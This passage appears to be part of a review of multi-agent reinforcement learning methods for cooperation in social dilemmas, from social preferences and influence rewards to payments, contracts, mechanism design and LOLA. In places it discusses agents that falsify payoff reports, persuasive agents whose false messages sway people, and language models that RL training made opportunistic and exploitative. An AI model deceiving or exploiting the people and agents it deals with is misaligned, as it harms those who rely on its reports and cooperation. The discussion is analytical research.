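They trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time for each game. In some populations every agent had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average. The games were Clean Up and HarvestPatch, a version of Commons Harvest with the apples in separate patches. In the table, an equality score of 1 means everyone received the same amount, and 0 means one agent received everything.

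| Targets | HarvestPatch total | HarvestPatch equality | Clean Up total | Clean Up equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The 90° populations produced a lot but shared it unequally. An agent with this target avoids the penalty by earning nothing while others earn something, and not every agent can do this at once. Most agents cleaned or held back, and a few specialised in collecting apples.

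McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity helps, and mixed populations did have higher median returns in both games. However, they did not test a uniform population at 75°, so some of the advantage in the bottom row may come from the angle rather than from diversity. At 45°, the only average they tested with both uniform and mixed populations, the mixed population also failed in Clean Up. The evidence is stronger that a very high target can produce a few rich agents and many poor ones.

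### Comparing payoffs on different scales

Both designs compare agents' payoffs by subtraction or division, which makes sense only if the payoffs are on the same scale. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two prisoners, the second of whom has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If the first cooperates and the second defects, the first gets three years and the second gets five. The second has exploited the first but still looks worse off, so an inequity-averse first prisoner would incur a guilt penalty for being ahead.

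Demir and colleagues tested this in Commons Harvest with ten agents, five earning 0.5 per apple and five earning 1.5. Under inequity aversion, the low earners stopped moving. Under social value orientation with a target, both groups fired equally often, but the high earners were out of the game more. The low earners were evidently aiming at them, because removing a high earner narrowed the earnings gap.

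The proposed remedy measures where each agent's running total falls between the lowest and highest values it has reached so far, and compares these positions instead of the raw totals. This removed the difference in how often the two groups were hit and made the harvest more sustainable. But it treats a permanently low income as normal, so an agent at the top of a poor range counts as doing well. The method no longer needs everyone's payoffs at every step, but agents still must pass on records of how they and others are doing. People cannot supply such a record, and a rival's agent might falsify it.

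Mohamed and colleagues let the agent estimate its co-players' payoffs from its own experience. It learns to predict its own payoff from what it observes and does, then applies that prediction to what happens to its co-players. For instance, an agent that has earned 10 by walking through a door can recognise that a co-player at the door has just gained something. In one variant, the agent also estimates what it would go on to earn from the co-player's position, so it no longer judges a co-player who has just cleaned the river to be badly off.

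In Clean Up with five agents, members of the most productive group had access to true payoffs, and each added the average of the others' payoffs to its own. The group collected 1,530 apples, but its poorest member got none, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Inequity-averse agents that used estimated payoffs and looked ahead collected about 12% fewer apples, but each did roughly a fifth of the cleaning and ate a fifth of the apples.

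The same look-ahead failed when agents saw only a 15-by-15 window of the map. It compared values from windows showing different places, so inequity-averse agents reacted to gaps that did not exist. A simpler benevolent preference still worked. It influenced how strongly the agent learned from each action instead of changing the agent's reward.

The method assumes that others value what the agent values. When two of the five agents valued apples at 2 instead of 1, the agents still cooperated, but those two ate about as many apples as the others, so no method accounted for their stronger preference. The agents also had access to each other's observations and actions during training. An agent that interacts with a person can't safely rely on either shared values or this access.

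### Rewarding influence

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoid payoffs entirely and reward an agent for changing what others do. The agent's reward is a weighted sum of its own payoff and an influence term:

$$c^k=\sum_{j\neq k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left[\,p(a^j\mid a^k,s^j)\;\big\|\;p(a^j\mid s^j)\,\right]$$

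The first probability is how likely co-player j is to take each action, given what agent k actually did. The second is that same probability averaged over everything k might have done. The KL divergence D measures how much the two differ. Suppose j turns left half the time on average, but 90% of the time after k's actual move. The influence reward is then 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

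In the first experiment, agents rewarded for influence raised the group's total reward in both Clean Up and Commons Harvest. In one recording of Clean Up, an influencer moved only when it was going after an apple, so its movement signaled to a co-player that there was an apple outside the co-player's view. In the second experiment, agents could send each other symbols and were rewarded for the influence of these messages. In the third, each agent had its own model for predicting the others' actions, so it no longer needed access to their policies. These agents collected more reward than the inequity-averse agents from Hughes and colleagues, without seeing anyone else's payoff.

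But the reward in the example is 0.37 whether the co-player turned left to reach an apple or to escape a beam. Jaques and colleagues accept that an agent could gain influence through actions that harm others. They argue that messages are safer, because a listener trained only on its own payoff will learn to ignore useless ones. As evidence, they report that the agents most influenced by messages also tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Clean Up and 0.34 in Commons Harvest. These figures come from 100 runs with different settings and random seeds, so the correlation may arise partly because learning went better in some runs than in others.

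The argument also depends on the listener meeting the same speaker many times, as Jaques and colleagues acknowledge. In a single encounter, a false message can influence the listener as much as a true one. A person dealing with a persuasive agent may have no chance to learn that its messages are unreliable, and the agent would still earn its influence reward.

### Exploiting a fixed preference

Suppose an agent gives a co-player's payoff the same weight as its own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, it then chooses the action with the higher joint payoff. Against a defector, cooperating gives a total of 5 and defecting gives 2, so the agent always cooperates and receives 0 while the defector receives 5. The equal weighting that makes the agent cooperate also leaves a selfish co-player with no reason to cooperate. Inequity aversion avoids this problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma because it penalizes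 an agent for earning less than its co-player, but the guilty agents in Clean Up could still end up cleaning for free-riders.

There is little evidence about deliberate attacks on these preferences. In the preliminary draft *Adversarial Attacks in Cooperative AI*, Fujimoto and Pedersen (2021) tampered with the numbers that two trading agents used to represent each other's private information. Untouched pairs nearly always learned the best policy within 1,000 episodes, while pairs under attack did so much less often. The experiment included no social preference of the kind described here, and for social dilemmas the draft only sketches an attack, in which an adversary alters the victim's network until it defects. A co-player could also mount a simpler attack by under-reporting its own payoffs, since an agent that relies on those reports would then favour it.

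### Random preferences that agents are unsure of

One response is to train agents under many different preferences, so that they learn to judge how a co-player is behaving. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, drew a new table of weights T for every training episode:

$$R'_i=\sum_j T_{ij}\,r_j$$

The weights in each row of T add up to 1. The agents are divided at random into groups, and agents in the same group share payoffs to varying degrees. Each agent sees the weights only with random noise added, and the amount of noise differs between agents. An agent that cannot tell from the weights whether a co-player is a friend has to find out from the co-player's actions. At test time, Baker removed the sharing and the noise, so the agents played the original game with purely selfish rewards.

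In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained selfishly always defected. Agents trained with random preferences cooperated with each other, and defected more against a player that always defected than against one that always cooperated. This conditional behaviour never appeared when agents shared rewards equally within their groups and knew exactly who belonged to which group. In a three-player version, agents defected more often against a player they had seen defect, even if they had never played against it before.

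In another test, Oasis, three simulated creatures competed for food that could support only two. Agents trained with random preferences survived longer on average than selfish ones, because two of them tended to join forces and keep the third from the food. A single agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode. The training had taught the agents to form partnerships without concern for those left out.

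Baker also warns that agents that can choose when to defect may choose wrongly. For example, two players that copy each other's last move can get stuck in retaliation after one mistake. Training is also slow. In Oasis, 1,000 rounds of updates used about 3.8 million episodes.

### Inferring how altruistic someone is

An agent could also protect itself by estimating how much a co-player cares about others before deciding how to treat it. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, model each player's effective reward as

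$$R_i=r_i+\frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq i}r_k$$

An agent with a λ of 0 is selfish. A λ of 1 gives the others' average payoff the same weight as the agent's own, and a λ of −1 gives it an equal negative weight. Neither r nor λ can be observed directly. A cook who hands over an onion may want to help a colleague or may just want the soup made. Watching the cook work with a different colleague helps to separate these explanations, because the cook's own tastes stay the same while the colleague's change. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that seeing every player in two sufficiently different groups is enough to identify λ exactly, provided the players' behaviour is in equilibrium.

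Their practical method first estimates the players' policies from their actions, then looks for payoffs and altruism levels that would make those policies close to the best available. In random three-player games, the error in estimated altruism was 0.024 with several groups and 0.352 with only one, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. They then simulated a kitchen with three slightly antisocial cooks, two working at a time, and replaced one with an agent set to a chosen level of altruism. With estimates from all three pairings, the agent helped its partner almost exactly as intended. With an older method that used data from only one pair, raising the intended altruism didn't help the partner and sometimes made things worse, because the agent had misunderstood what its partner wanted.

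All the cooks were programs, and the largest game had only 3,420 states. The model also assumes that players know each other's payoffs and are equally altruistic towards everyone. Real people often help those who help them, so a single λ would describe them badly. It would also be a bad description of the reciprocating agents that Baker trained.

### Language models

Language models reflect much human social behaviour before anyone adds a social preference, but further training can override it. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found that standard reinforcement learning in social dilemmas made models that were initially inclined to cooperate opportunistic, and that the trained models could exploit even advanced models. Their remedy changes how the agent learns in response to its co-player rather than adding a social preference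 to its reward.

*SAVOIR* (2026) changes the reward used to train conversational agents by reinforcement learning. It scores each utterance for its contribution to the agent's goal and for things like building a relationship. Rewarding relationship-building differs from giving weight to the other person's payoff, since a negotiator can be pleasant throughout and still take most of the money.

Researchers can also specify an SVO in a model's instructions, without retraining the model. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) applies this to the Centipede Game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game and take the larger share of a pot or pass and let the pot grow. People with a higher SVO tend to cooperate more in this game. "Alignment" in the title means similarity to human choices, so a model told to be selfish counts as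 better aligned if it defects as selfish people do.

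## Payments, penalties and rules

Only an agent's own designer can give it a social preference. Selfish agents may still cooperate if someone changes their incentives by paying those who cooperate, fining those who defect, or setting rules for dividing what a group produces. Changing incentives suits agents with different owners, since nobody has to alter another party's agent. But someone has to fund the payments, impose the fines and enforce the rules.

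### Gifts

In the simplest scheme, gifting, each agent has an extra action that hands some of its own reward to a co-player. In Clean Up, an agent could use this to reward another for cleaning the river. However, a gift can't bind anyone in advance. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, player 1 might promise player 2 a gift of 2.5 for cooperating. Once player 2 has cooperated, player 1 does better by keeping the 2.5, so a player 2 that foresees this will defect. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) cites a proof that gifting cannot change a game's Nash equilibria, which are the combinations of policies where no player gains by changing only its own.

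Agents that meet many times could benefit from giving gifts, but ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble discovering this. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) explain in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* that a gift lowers the giver's reward at once, while the benefit arrives only after the recipient has changed its policy, usually many episodes later. The giver's algorithm adds up rewards within a single episode, so it includes the loss but not the later benefit.

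### Learning what a payment buys

Yang and colleagues' own method, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), builds the recipient's learning into the payer's calculation. Besides its policy, each agent has an incentive function, a neural network that takes in what the agent observes and what its co-players do, and sets a payment for each of them. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode and pay one another.
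2. Each agent updates its policy to raise its own payoff plus the payments it receives.
3. The agents play a second episode with the updated policies.
4. Each payer adjusts its incentive function to raise its payoff from the second episode, minus a weighted cost for what it paid in the first.

Let η be the parameters of payer i's incentive function, θ̂ the parameters of recipient j's policy after the update, and J the payer's payoff in the second episode. The payer follows the gradient

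$$\nabla_{\eta^i}J^i=\sum_{j\neq i}\left(\nabla_{\eta^i}\hat\theta^j\right)^{T}\nabla_{\hat\theta^j}J^i$$

The first factor is how a small change in the payment would have changed the recipient's update. The second is how a small change in the recipient's new policy affects the payer. Their product is how a small change in the payment affects the payer through what the recipient learned.

A simplified version of the Prisoner's Dilemma shows both factors. Suppose player 1 defects and pays x whenever player 2 cooperates, which player 2 does with probability p. Player 2 gets x by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so one learning step changes p by β(x − 1), where β is the learning rate. If x is above 1, p rises with every update, and each extra unit of payment adds β to the change in p. Before the payment, player 1 gets 5 if player 2 cooperates and 1 otherwise, so its expected payoff rises by 4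 times any increase in p. Multiplying the two factors gives a gain of 4β per extra unit of payment, which player 1 weighs against the cost of paying more.

Player 1 still defects, though. It gives player 2 a little over 1 for cooperating and keeps almost 4. When Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the ordinary learner also cooperated while the LIO agent defected. Two LIO agents ended up close to mutual cooperation, and the researchers prove that an idealised version of the method always reaches it.

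In the escape room game, where some players must hold a lever so that another can leave, LIO agents came close to the best possible total rewards of 9 for two players and 8 for three. Agents that had only a gift action sometimes solved the game, but their results varied widely between runs. In a two-player Clean Up, one LIO agent cleaned while the other collected nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Their combined reward came close to that of a central controller trained on the joint reward.

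The payments in Clean Up became less accurate during training. Until about episode 35,000, the apple-picker paid much more for successful cleaning than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. After episode 40,000 it paid for misses too, probably because its partner no longer missed and the apple-picker had forgotten the difference. Payments for the wrong action can undo what a partner has learned, and one agent that had been cleaning reliably stopped cleaning for a while during training.

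To calculate the first factor in the gradient, the payer must know or estimate the recipient's observations, actions and rewards, and it assumes that the recipient updates its behavior by a reinforcement learning formula. Nobody has such a formula for a person. The recipients in these games also cannot refuse a payment, and Yang and colleagues leave open how to stop an agent from using payments to exploit others.

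### Incentives that nobody wants to fund

When agents give up some of their own reward to provide incentives, they face a second dilemma. Everyone benefits if somebody rewards cooperators or punishes defectors, but each agent would rather leave it to others. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2021) found that with existing incentive methods, cooperation rose and collapsed in regular cycles.

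Dong and colleagues explain the cycles with a one-step game for ten agents. A contributor pays 1 to add 3 to a shared good, a defector takes a share without paying, and a nonparticipant stays out and receives 1. Without punishment, defectors displace contributors, and nonparticipants then displace defectors. The researchers also added punishers, who contribute and pay 0.35 to fine a defector 2. A punisher earns 0.35 less than a plain contributor for each expected defector. Punishers therefore turn into plain contributors, the fines stop, and the defectors return. In this analysis, no starting mix of agents led to lasting cooperation.

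Two changes made cooperation stable from some starting points. In the first, punishers also fined contributors who failed to punish. In the second, contributors and punishers, who behaved alike in the game, were pushed towards making the same choice about punishing: whichever group was in the minority switched to the majority's behaviour with probability 0.2. The second change worked from a wider range of starting points, but it relies on someone who can push all the agents in this way. An owner who wanted to save the cost of punishing would have a reason to remove the push.

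### Punishment that responds to results

Punishing co-players who won't change can also waste the punisher's reward. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) designed agents that punish less when punishment isn't working. Each agent trains a network to predict which of a co-player's actions would hurt the agent's reward most. An action counts as defection if the network gives it more than an equal share of the probability, and the agent fines the most harmful actions most heavily. The agent then checks whether the co-player defects less often from one period to the next. The more periods in which defection failed to fall, the less likely the agent is to punish.

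They first tested this in a repeated public goods game. Five agents each decide whether to put 1 into a pool, which the game triples and splits equally among all five. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its 1, so it loses 0.4 by contributing. If the other four agents each fine a defector δ, the defector loses 4δ, so contributing is better when δ is above 0.1. In practice the fines had to be somewhat larger. A fine of 0.3 produced full cooperation even when the punisher lost 1.4 by imposing it, while a fine of 0.2 worked only if the punisher lost at most 0.4.

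Four games on a grid followed. In Snowdrift, any of four agents can clear a pile of snow. The agent that clears it loses 4, and everyone gains 6. In a grid version of the Stag Hunt, at least two of the four agents must hunt together to catch a stag. In Foraging, some of the 12 agents can pick forbidden berries worth 4, which permanently lowers the value of the ordinary berries from 3 to 1. The table compares group totals for the full method with two reduced versions.

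| Game | Full method | Untrained defection detector | Fixed probability of punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 24.6 | 0.0 | 24.6 |
| Snowdrift | 119.6 | 31.8 | 119.5 |
| Stag Hunt | 19.0 | 0.0 | 19.0 |
| Foraging | 439.3 | 60.6 | 438.8 |

Nearly all the benefit came from recognising defection. Adjusting the probability made almost no difference, because the agents soon stopped defecting and there was little left to punish. It did help against programmed opponents that always defected, by reducing useless fines.

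These totals leave out the fines and the cost of imposing them, so they overstate the gain wherever agents kept punishing. A formula, rather than the agent, determines whether to punish. This avoids the dilemma Dong and colleagues describe without solving it, since an owner could save money by switching the formula off. Because the detector checks for harm to the agent itself, a co-player might be fined for reaching a free apple first, which lowers the agent's reward but isn't wrongdoing.

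Punishment can also escalate. Tang and colleagues compared their method with one that gives agents a bonus for joining in punishments the group approves of. Under the bonus method, both agents in Coins came to punish every action, and neither learned to collect coins. Agents trained with a second method that rewards punishing neglected the game, and they did worse than plain independent learners in three of the four grid games. The bonus was meant to solve the funding problem, but it made punishing worthwhile whether or not anyone had defected.

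### Binding contracts

A contract lets agents settle payments and fines in advance, so that nobody can back out later. Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay that cooperator 2.5. A player's reward is then:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 + 2.5 = 2.5 |
| Defect | 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 | 1 |

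Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does. Both players have a reason to sign the contract, because each would get 3 with it and 1 without it. If both then cooperate, nobody pays the fine. The fine has to be more than 2, though. With a fine of 1.5, a player would get 3.5 by defecting against a cooperator and 1.5 by cooperating with a defector, which turns the game into Chicken.

Christoffersen and colleagues extend this to Markov games. One agent proposes a contract with transfers that depend on the state and everyone's actions, and it may include a payment for signing. If any other agent refuses, they all play the original game. The researchers prove that if the proposer can choose from a wide enough range of contracts and everyone sees the full state, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the highest possible total payoff. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, each agent's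 policy is the best choice from every state onwards, which rules out threats that an agent would not carry out.

The proof also implies that the proposer gets the whole gain, because it only has to offer the others what they would get by refusing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, player 2 would get 1 by refusing, so player 1 can charge it a signing fee of 2. Both then cooperate, and player 1 ends up with 5 while player 2 gets 1, the same as under mutual defection. Letting more than one agent propose contracts, which might seem fairer, removes the guarantee of the highest total. Limiting the size of transfers is another option, but it can also lower the total.

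Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts with two, four and eight agents. Each contract had a single adjustable number. In Clean Up, for example, it was a payment of up to 0.2 for each piece of waste cleaned, and in Harvest, a version of Commons Harvest, it was a fine of up to 10 for eating an apple with few other apples nearby. In a traffic game, an ambulance that loses 100 for every step of delay can pay the cars ahead, which lose only 1 per step, to let it through.

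Standard training often failed in the larger games, because agents had to judge contracts before they knew how to play under them. The researchers therefore had agents practise under randomly chosen contracts first, and then learn which ones to propose and accept. In Clean Up, Harvest and the traffic game, contracts with this method did at least as well as a single controller trained on the total reward, except in Harvest with two agents. There, the map was large enough that the agents rarely got in each other's way, and selfish training did best.

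In these simulations the training code changes the rewards directly, so the agents cannot break a contract. Outside a simulation, somebody has to observe the actions, decide whether they fall under the contract and collect the money. The researchers wrote the terms by hand, including how many nearby apples counted as few. Writing such terms requires knowing beforehand which behaviour causes the problem.

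### Incentives tuned to one reward scale

A fine that deters defection can stop working if the payoffs change scale. If every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma above were ten times larger, defecting against a cooperator would bring 50 − 2.5 = 47.5 after the fine, compared with 30 for cooperating. The game would have the same structure, but the fine would be too small to deter defection. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* that worn sensors, shifting demand or the move from simulation to real equipment can cause such changes.

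A method called DRIVE uses the agents' rewards to set the incentive. An agent that has just done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to nearby agents. A neighbour replies with its own recent average minus the reported reward. The first agent adds this difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it. With several neighbours, only the lowest difference counts. Suppose one player repeatedly defects and gets 5 while the other cooperates and gets 0. The reply is 0 − 5 = −5, so the defector ends up with 0 and the cooperator with 5. This swap makes cooperating the better choice whether the other player cooperates or defects, and this remains true if all the payoffs are multiplied by ten.

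Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in Coins with two and four agents, and in a 12-agent Harvest, running each method 20 times for 4,000 rounds of training. With constant rewards, it did about as well in Coins and Harvest as MATE, a method in which agents exchange tokens of fixed value. The researchers then changed the rewards during training in four ways:

- a steady rise to five times the original size
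- a decay to about 2% of it
- a jump to ten times the original, followed by further steps up
- an oscillation that gradually died away

The first three had no significant effect on DRIVE. Under the fourth, cooperation dipped whenever the rewards came close to zero, and then recovered. MATE coped only with the steady rise in Harvest. In all other cases it cooperated much less than before, sometimes less than agents with no incentives. LIO's performance remained steady in four-agent Coins but deteriorated in the other games, although it learns its incentives instead of using fixed ones.

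These experiments changed all the agents' rewards by the same formula, so they did not test cases where one agent's rewards grow and another's do not. DRIVE might handle such cases badly because it compares raw rewards, as the inequity-averse agents in the previous section did. An agent that earns more than its neighbour through useful work gives up the difference, just as an exploiter would. DRIVE also depends on honest reports, and Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that a false reply could penalize an agent that has done nothing wrong.

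### A designer outside the game

Agents that pay, fine or report to each other have reasons to cheat. An outside designer can avoid some of these problems by controlling the incentives for the whole group. *IQ-Flow* (Guresti, Vanlioglu and Ure, 2023) uses records of the agents' play to estimate which action in each situation would be best for the group and which would be best for the agent itself under the current incentives. It then adjusts the incentives until the two actions match. In the terms used earlier, this makes T smaller than R and P smaller than S, which removes both greed and fear.

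Unlike LIO, this method does not require information about how the agents learn. It outperformed a centralised version of LIO in the escape room and in two-player Clean Up. In Clean Up, incentives the system had learned beforehand also worked significantly better than giving both agents a shared reward. The designer still needs to know everyone's payoffs, and the incentives come from outside the game, so somebody must be willing to provide them.

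The cost of encouraging cooperation depends on whether the designer uses rewards or fines. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a designer could make cooperation the best choice by giving each cooperator a bonus of 2.5, but would then pay out 5 in every round in which both cooperate. A fine of 2.5 for defecting would have the same effect on the players' choices and cost nothing once both cooperate. The review *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes a system trained to encourage cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where both rewards and fines cost it something. It learned to reward cooperators at first, then switch to fining defectors as cooperation spread and rewards became expensive.

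The same review describes the AI Economist, a larger experiment in which a learning system set taxes. Simulated workers gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for income. The system chose the tax rate for each income bracket to maximise productivity multiplied by equality, and the proceeds went back to everyone in equal shares. The researchers compared its taxes with the US federal schedule and with no taxes. The system set rates above 50% for every income level, reaching 80% for people on lower incomes. The workers learned to avoid tax by moving income from one year to another.

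Tacchetti and colleagues doubt that voters would accept such taxes, and they note that simulated workers may respond to taxes differently from people. Because all the taxpayers were programs, the results show what the system can find in a simulated economy but are weak evidence about how a real population would respond.

### Letting people vote on a learned rule

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a system on people's choices, then tested its rule on new groups. They recruited participants online in the UK and the US and paid them up to £8, depending partly on how they did. In each round, four players received coins and decided how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule then divided it among the players. One player, the "head", received 10 coins every round. The other three each received the same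 amount, either 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins depending on the group.

The system controlled only the division of the fund. Its main competitors were three rules based on political philosophies:

- **Strict egalitarian:** everyone gets an equal share.
- **Libertarian:** everyone gets back 1.6 times what they put in.
- **Liberal egalitarian:** shares depend on the fraction of their coins that players put in.

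Suppose the head player contributes 5 of its 10 coins and the others contribute all 4 of theirs. The fund grows from 17 to 27.2, and the rules divide it as follows:

| Rule | Head player | Each other player |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Each rule has a drawback. Under the strict egalitarian rule, players can benefit from others' contributions without contributing themselves, and contributions fell over time. The libertarian rule encourages everyone to contribute but preserves the initial inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the head player in this example puts in 5 and gets back 3.9. Even if all four players contributed everything, the head player would put in 10 and get back only 8.8. In the experiments, head players' contributions under this rule did not rise over time, while the poorer players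 learned to contribute more.

Training the system on live participants would have taken too long, so Koster and colleagues used data from about 4,000 earlier games to train neural networks to imitate human players. These simulated players tended to vote for whichever rule paid them more relative to the coins they started with. The system learned to maximise their votes for its own rule. The researchers then had new groups of people play ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival, and vote for the one they wanted to play under again. The screens called the rules "referee A" and "referee B", and players did not know which came from an AI system.

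| Rival | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% of 776 |
| Libertarian | 60.8% of 740 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% of 1,744 |
| Rule trained on simulated selfish players | 57.2% of 736 |
| Trained human referees | 62.4% of 244 |

The human referees were 61 former players who had practised for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. They responded less to contributions than the system did, and in particular gave poorer players too little credit for contributing most of what they had.

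The learned rule was close to the liberal egalitarian one, but returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. The vote between these two rules was the closest, and the learned rule's share fell as starting amounts became more unequal. It won 64.5% of the votes when all players started with the same amount, 54.5% under moderate inequality, and 47.4% in the most unequal groups, where there was no reliable difference. When all players start with the same amount, there is no initial inequality to correct, and the liberal egalitarian rule pays exactly the same as the libertarian one.

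Other systems have influenced people's cooperation by changing who interacts with whom. Tacchetti and colleagues describe one that used a fixed rule to advise people in a network to break off contact with uncooperative partners, and cooperation increased. They expect learning systems to increase cooperation more effectively, but warn that opaque algorithms could have side effects like the polarisation seen on social media.

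### Majorities, minorities and simulated voters

A system that maximises votes among three poorer players and one richer player has an incentive to take from the richer one. The rule trained on simulated selfish players did this, paying mostly the three poorer players. It lost the vote because real people in the richer role soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone. Richer players were protected because the others needed their money. A minority with nothing to withhold would lack that protection, but the experiment did not include one.

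Koster and colleagues raise the objection themselves, calling it the tyranny of the majority. They reply that in realistic income distributions the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged, so majority rule is less worrying for this question. That is reasonable for dividing a fund between rich and poor, but it doesn't help when the minority is the disadvantaged group. The researchers accept that their method could then favour the majority. They suggest adding protections for minorities to the system's objective, much as laws protect minorities in a democracy, but did not test this. They also present the method as a way to develop proposals, and want elected representatives to decide whether to use them.

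The later review, which shares several authors with the experiment, suggests choosing more carefully whom to consult, using more sophisticated voting rules, and selecting representatives by lot. It also acknowledges that training on votes leaves out much of democracy, including deliberation and institutions.

Another problem is that simulated voters learn from people's behaviour under old rules, but the system uses them to predict behaviour under a rule nobody has tried. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a method that reduces this problem through repeated cycles. Starting with a random rule, the method collects votes from people, trains simulated players on the results, uses them to improve the rule, and tests the improved rule on new people. After about seven cycles, the resulting rule was more popular than strong alternatives designed by researchers. But participants who know their choices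 will train the system could behave strategically to influence it, and the review describes no guarantee against this.

A vote among new participants, as in Koster and colleagues' experiment, can reveal mistakes that affect most people, but it is much less likely to reveal one that affects only a small group, because that group's votes hardly change the total.

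## Reciprocity and shaping what others learn

Payments and fines need a currency and someone to enforce them. An agent that meets the same co-player many times may need neither, because it can make its future cooperation depend on what the co-player does now.

### Tit-for-tat

The simplest policy of this kind is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the co-player's last action. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and let a payoff in the next round count γ times as much as one now. Against tit-for-tat, a player could:

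- always cooperate and get 3 every round, worth 3/(1 − γ) in total
- always defect and get 5 once, then 1 every round, worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ)
- alternate between defecting and cooperating and get 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth 5/(1 − γ²)

Against tit-for-tat, cooperating beats constant defection if γ is above 1/2 and beats alternation if γ is above 2/3. Tit-for-tat therefore works only if the future matters enough. Two drivers who will never meet again have no future cooperation to withhold. The same problem arises when players know which round is last. Nobody has a reason to cooperate in that round, so defecting in the round before it loses no future cooperation, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains that players need to be unable to foresee how long the game will last.

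Versions of tit-for-tat that sometimes forgive a defection are less likely to get stuck in retaliation after a mistake, according to *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*.

In a Markov game there is no single action to copy. Lerer and Peysakhovich solved this in Coins by training a cooperative policy and a selfish one. Their agent tracks how much its co-player has gained by not cooperating, and switches to the selfish policy when that total gets too high. Lerer and Peysakhovich wrote this rule themselves, but later researchers wanted agents to learn reciprocity on their own.

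### From naive learning to LOLA

An independent learner treats its co-player's policy as fixed each time it updates its own. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two players' policies, and let V₁ and V₂ be the players' expected long-run payoffs. Player 1 changes θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂). In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two such "naive" learners usually end up defecting.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, had player 1 look one step further ahead. Their method, LOLA, raises the payoff that player 1 would get after player 2's next update:

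$$V_1\bigl(\theta_1,\;\theta_2+\eta\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)\bigr)$$

The gradient ∇V₂, taken over θ₂, is the direction in which player 2 would change its policy to raise its own payoff, and η is the size of its step. For a small step, this is approximately

$$V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)+\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2)^T\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1$$

Player 2's gradient depends on θ₁, so player 1 can influence what player 2 learns. Differentiating with respect to θ₁, and ignoring the effect of θ₁ on the last factor, gives the LOLA update, where δ is player 1's own step size:

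$$\Delta\theta_1=\delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1+\delta\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1)^T\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2$$

The first term is the naive learning update. The second multiplies how much player 1 would gain from a change in player 2's policy by how much player 1 can influence that change. The LIO agents in the previous section make a similar calculation to set the rewards they give other agents, whereas LOLA agents influence others only through their ordinary moves.

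A small example shows how this can produce tit-for-tat. Suppose player 1 cooperates with probability a after player 2 cooperates and with probability b after player 2 defects. Player 2 cooperates with probability q in every round. All three probabilities start at 0.5, and each player tries to maximize its average payoff per round.

A naive player 1 finds that raising either a or b lowers its payoff, at a rate of 0.75 in both cases, so it reduces both and ends up defecting. A LOLA player also considers player 2's incentive to cooperate, which at q = 0.5 is

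$$\frac{\partial V_2}{\partial q}=3a-4b-1$$

This starts at −1.5, so player 2 is learning to defect. Raising a makes cooperation more attractive to player 2, and raising b makes it less attractive. Player 1 gains at a rate of 3.5 as q rises, so its LOLA gradient is −0.75 + 10.5η for a and −0.75 − 14η for b. If η is above about 0.07, player 1 becomes more cooperative after cooperation and less cooperative after defection. If η is below this, player 1 loses more by rewarding player 2's cooperation than it gains from the rise in q, and it drifts towards defection like a naive learner.

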